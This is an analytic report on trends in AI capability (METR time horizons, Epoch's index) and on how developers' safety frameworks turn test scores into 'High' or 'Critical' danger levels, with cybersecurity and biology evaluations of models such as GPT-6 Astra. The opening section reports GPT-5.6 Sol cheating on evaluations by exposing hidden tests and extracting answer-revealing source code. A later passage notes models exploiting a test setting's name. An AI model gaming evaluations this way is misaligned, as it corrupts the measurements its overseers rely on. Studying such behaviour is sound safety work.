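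The scoring rule can matter even more than the shortage of tasks. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In some tasks the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

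| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon looks slightly shorter than Mythos Preview's 16 hours, two doublings longer, or at least four doublings longer, depending on the estimate. Four doublings would take about 16 months at the usual pace.

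Leaving out the disputed attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting those attempts as failures may be too harsh, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task legitimately. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models on software and research tasks.

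### A steadier line on Epoch's index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the method for a similar index of mathematical ability. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is treated as a logistic function of a(θ − d), where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. METR uses the same kind of curve but bases difficulty on how long humans take. Epoch AI infers difficulty from which models succeed, so it needs no human testers, but scores on its scale don't translate directly into hours.

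The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro led with 155. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a rise of about 15 points a year, close to the earlier trend. If the rate had doubled after December 2025, the leading score would have been about 175.

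The rate varies widely over shorter periods. The top score rose by 3.2 points in the seven weeks between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, a rate of 23 points a year, and by 0.8 points in the next seven weeks, a rate of 6 points a year. Each score has a 90% interval of about 3 points either way, so neither rate is reliable.

The same progress can look linear on the ECI and exponential in hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's data. The two figures are not independent, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested. Over three years, growth of 14 points a year adds 42 points to the ECI and multiplies the horizon by about 340.

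The index can also miss important changes. Epoch's table has no score for Mythos Preview, the model that prompted much of the talk of a jump. A single score also averages over different skills. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics, but on Epoch's software engineering index it scores 164, below Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic at 167.

### An acceleration in 2024 and a disputed one in 2026

There is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

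In a later report, Epoch tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well each predicted the rest. For the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and the mathematics index, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. More frequent releases can make progress look faster, so Epoch also checked that they had not created the effect.

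On a fourth measure, based on an unusual set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at these problems and no external tools, so developers may not have trained them for these conditions. But the record covers only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can use that check in training.

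The 2026 dispute is about a further acceleration. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but called that figure very uncertain.

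Whether this was a jump or a change of slope depends partly on which models are plotted. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because their results keep rising faster than the old trend. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew the graph with different selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

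Mistaking a one-off jump for a faster trend makes forecasts too high. Suppose an index rises steadily by 15 points a year and, in one year, also jumps by 8 points. It gains 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the old rate. Someone who extends that rate will expect 23 more points the following year, but if the jump doesn't repeat, the index will gain only 15.

Anthropic's progress can differ from the frontier's because the frontier follows whichever company is ahead. In Epoch's table, Anthropic's scores rose by 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They then rose by 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and about a fifth of that gain was catching up with the leader. If the second period ends with Fable 5.1 in September instead, the rate is about 18 points a year. The public scores suggest that Anthropic's progress sped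 up somewhat, but how much depends on which model ends the period.

METR's conclusion is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR warns that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. It is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Both claims can be true if the spending went into things other than computing power, but the published data are not enough to determine how much of the acceleration came from AI.

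### Measuring AI on a developer's own work

Naam mainly argues that benchmarks overstate both how much agents can do at work and how fast that is growing. From data published by OpenAI and Google, he estimates that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the predicted horizons three or four times as long as his estimates.

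Growth on this work can look fast or slow, depending on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each group placed near its middle, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of about a year and a half. The curve became flatter because the success rate improved proportionally more on the longer tasks. The calculation is rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in the table.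 Naam, using more detailed data, also finds slow growth in the 80% horizon.

The tasks may also have changed during those months. If researchers gave agents harder problems as the agents improved, the success rates would understate the improvement. Averages over all research tasks also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them and 25% when they wrote code for running finished models.

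On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. It also added tasks that depend on judgement, where models did worse. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

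A count of zero does not show how close the designs came to being useful. METR would need to compare graded scores for designs from successive models to see whether the designs are getting closer.

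## Danger thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

A developer has to decide from test scores when a model needs stronger protection. Several companies have published safety frameworks that define a few levels of dangerous capability in advance and list what the company must do at each one.

### From many scores to two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A model at "Critical" could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. An internal advisory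 group reviews the evidence, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

Other developers use similar steps. Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023, and Google DeepMind introduced Critical Capability Levels in 2024.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a developer converts test scores into a danger level. It compares the model's results on four biology tests with cut-offs based on expert performance. The last column counts refusals as correct answers, because a model trained to refuse a question may still be able to answer it correctly.

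| Test | Cut-off | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passes three tests if refusals count and two if they don't. OpenAI uses the more cautious count and treats the model as High.

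A declared level has no intermediate values, so it changes in a step even when the scores rise smoothly. In the chain rule from the first section, the declaration adds another cut-off to f. The step is deliberate, because a duty to encrypt a model or delay its release needs a definite starting point. But a very small difference in the evidence can change what a company must do.

The written definitions also stay the same while the tests used to apply them change. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests, so readers have to find them in each model's report. Between February and September 2026, OpenAI replaced its main cybersecurity tests because models had come close to the maximum score. As a result, no single curve of test scores runs from its first model rated High in cybersecurity to its first rated Critical.

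### "High" for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. The model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex very capable but below this level.

In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the results of three tests, each with a cut-off that the company calls a "canary threshold":

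| Test | What counts | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | solving a puzzle within 12 attempts | same score | same score |
| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | success rate on single attempts | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range (attacks on simulated networks) | at least one success in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

A model reaches the threshold only when it has passed all three cut-offs, so the last one it passes determines the date. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough. OpenAI tests consistency with CVE-Bench, where the two models' scores differ by only 3 points. It ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance.

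The clearest change was on Cyber Range, where the number of scenarios passed rose from 8 to 12 out of 15. Even this rise wasn't steady, since the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed 9. The scoring also magnifies small changes. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 15% chance of passing a scenario, and one that succeeds in 10% has an 81% chance. The scoring is therefore sensitive to rare abilities, but a pass doesn't show that the model is reliable.

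Outside tests gave mixed results. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that success on simulated network attacks rose from 68% to 86%, while success at finding and exploiting flaws fell from 75% to 72%. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks.

OpenAI said that it could not rule out that the model had High capability, but it did not claim to have shown this. It described passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful on X, where he called the model the first that "hits" High, as Fortune (2026) reported.

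Requiring safeguards when a company "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability lowers the effective cut-off. Suppose the ability starts at 100 on some scale and tests place a model between 70 and 110, with a best estimate of 90. A company that acts on the best estimate would do nothing, while one that acts when it cannot rule out danger would add safeguards. The rule creates a safety margin whose width depends on how uncertain the tests are, not on how fast models are improving.

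### "Critical" for GPT-6 Astra

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and tests over the previous few days. The rules for handling Astra changed, although the model itself had not changed overnight. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also extended monitoring from training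 and testing to every use of Astra with tools.

On 1 September, OpenAI dropped the qualification and declared Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two rows come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post that reproduces OpenAI's figures, and the rest come from OpenAI's report on the model.

| Test | What earns credit | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
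|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | each stage towards an exploit | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | a complete exploit | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | recovering a protected flag | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | solving the challenge | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | at least one solution | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The size of the improvement depends on the test. Astra scored 21.5 points higher than Sol on ExploitBench, reaching the maximum score. The test gives up to 16 marks for each of 41 known flaws, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, because on one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory. On a version with newer flaws, noze reports scores of 11.5% for Sol and 39.0% for Astra.

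Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports only small differences between Sol and Astra on short tasks, where both were already strong, and almost none in avoiding detection, where Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. Astra improved on Sol mainly on harder problems that combine several skills.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and basic tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. In 29 hours, it produced a working exploit for a version of a browser that lacked some of the public release's security features. Adapting the exploit to the public release took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

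These are complete attacks, so they are better evidence for the Critical level than a rise in partial scores. But the first condition refers to "many" systems, and there is no set number of successes at which a few become many. Irregular found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Treating Astra as Critical was a reasonable precaution, but it required judgement because the scores were not enough to decide the level.

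### How far below the danger level a warning should be

If a developer tests only occasionally, a model can pass a danger level between two tests. The remedy is to set a lower warning level and begin preparing when a model reaches it. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every d months, tests are I months apart, and the developer needs R months to prepare safeguards. Then

warning level = danger level / 2^((I + R)/d).

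An ability that doubles every four months, roughly as METR's time horizons have, grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months. If tests are six months apart, an ability at about 35% of the danger level at one test would therefore reach that level by the next.

| Months between tests | Months to prepare | Growth to allow for | Warning level, as a share of danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
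| 1 | 0 | 1.2 times | 84% |
| 3 | 0 | 1.7 times | 59% |
| 6 | 0 | 2.8 times | 35% |
| 6 | 3 | 4.8 times | 21% |
| 12 | 0 | 8 times | 12.5% |

The margin also has to cover faster growth and measurement error. If the doubling time falls to three months, an ability grows fourfold between tests six months apart. The top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.5 times the estimate, so even a fourfold margin would not have covered the uncertainty in that measurement. OpenAI says its tests give a lower bound, because better tools or longer runs might bring out more ability from the same model.

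### Why a count of finished attacks may give no warning

The calculation works only for a quantity that grows at a fairly regular rate, and the share of attacks a model finishes doesn't grow that way. Suppose an attack has 16 equally hard stages and ends at the first failure. The number of stages a model can pass half the time starts at one and doubles every four months. The developer runs 20 attempts every six months and considers the model dangerous once it can finish 20% of them.

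| Month | Stages passed half the time | Average stages completed | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.002% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2% |
| 12 | 8 | 8.3 | 25% |
| 18 | 22.6 | 12.5 | 61% |

At month 6 the agent still has a 67% chance of failing all 20 attempts. The developer will therefore probably see success rates of zero, zero and about 25%, with no warning before the model passes the danger level. But the average number of stages completed, a partial-credit metric, more than triples by month 6.

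The same model can be used to set the warning level. An agent finishes 20% of attempts when it can pass 6.9 stages half the time. Dividing by 2.8 gives 2.4 stages, and an agent at that level completes 3.0 stages on average and finishes 1% of attempts. A warning level set at an average of three completed stages is easier to measure than one set at 1% of attempts finished, because an agent at that level would finish none of 20 attempts about four times in five.

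Partial credit helps less if one stage is much harder than the rest, as may be the case in AISI's 32-step attack, because the partial score can then jump too. A partial score can also reach its maximum too early. ExploitBench could show Sol's progress towards complete exploits, but Astra has now scored 100%, so the benchmark cannot show how much better the next model is.

A score of zero on CyScenarioBench was a poor guide to how soon a later model would solve some of its challenges. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none in February, and a few months later GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of ten at least once.

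### When developers test

The first frameworks scheduled tests partly by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling. Anthropic's 2023 framework called for them at every fourfold increase and at least every three months. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of further training, with early-warning tests to provide a safety margin between rounds.

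Developers can miss a change if they schedule tests only by compute or only by calendar time. If a company suddenly trains with ten times as much compute, its model could pass a danger threshold between two test dates. If it improves a finished model with better tools, the model could pass the threshold with almost no additional compute. Anthropic lengthened its calendar interval to six months in October 2024. With a doubling time of four months, this raises the growth between tests from a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. All three companies have revised their frameworks since then, so these intervals describe their initial approach and are not a guide to their current rules.

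METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' policies share, including the timing and frequency of tests and conditions for halting development. METR also stresses that each policy takes its own approach.

OpenAI's current triggers for testing are mostly events. Its 2025 framework provides for tests during development and before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by the company's employees, and release to others. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. This ties testing to when more people or systems become exposed to a model, but a model can improve a lot within the research stage, so tests during training also matter.

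In Europe, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new connections to other software increase the risk. These reviews may not involve repeating the tests.

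These rules may soon change again. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were reaching levels it had mostly imagined in 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

### Does it matter that a jump depends on the metric?

Network operators care whether an attacker gets in. Their data may be safe if a model completes 15 of an attack's 16 stages, but not if the next model completes all 16, even though the partial score rises by only 6 percentage points. Wei defended exact-match scoring in arithmetic on similar grounds, and the argument is stronger for cyberattacks because the harm from a completed attack does not depend on how we score the attempt. OpenAI's definition of Critical accordingly requires working exploits.

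Real harm can still rise more gradually than a model's unaided completion rate, because a skilled attacker may supply the one stage that the model cannot manage. OpenAI notes that in most current security research with AI agents, a person directs the work and steers the agent away from dead ends. The model therefore becomes useful to experts before it becomes useful to less skilled people, so the total number of successful attacks may climb over a long period even if each attacker's success comes suddenly.

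Attackers can also try repeatedly. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. For an attacker who can afford that many, the cost per success matters most, and it halves whenever the success rate doubles. Irregular estimates that a successful solution by Astra costs about a third as much as one by Sol. Repetition helps less against a defender who notices the first failed attempts and fixes the vulnerability.

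Smooth measures can provide time to prepare, but only if someone has chosen them beforehand. OpenAI had one such measure before its High decision. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. By December, eight weeks before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could be High. Scores on the same type of test did not change between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, so anyone waiting for another rise would have missed the change of level.

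Developers who choose a measure in advance also need to know what it predicts. OpenAI's proposed limits on prediction loss don't meet this requirement, because nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss. Its tests for the Critical level in biology are closer to a warning system, since they have graded scores and provisional cut-offs. One measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations on a human protein. Sol scored 0.30 and Astra 0.40, and the cut-off is 0.60. Two more gains of the same size would reach it. But OpenAI based the cut-off on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts, and says it is hard to set. A model could pass 0.60 without being able to design a dangerous pathogen, or gain that ability while still scoring below the cut-off.

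A measure can also become unreliable. OpenAI used to test whether models could pick out the one protein in five that binds to a target. It retired the test after finding, among other problems, that some versions of its models had inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that there was only one right answer. Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0%, against a provisional cut-off of 30%. Taken alone, those scores would suggest that the danger was receding.
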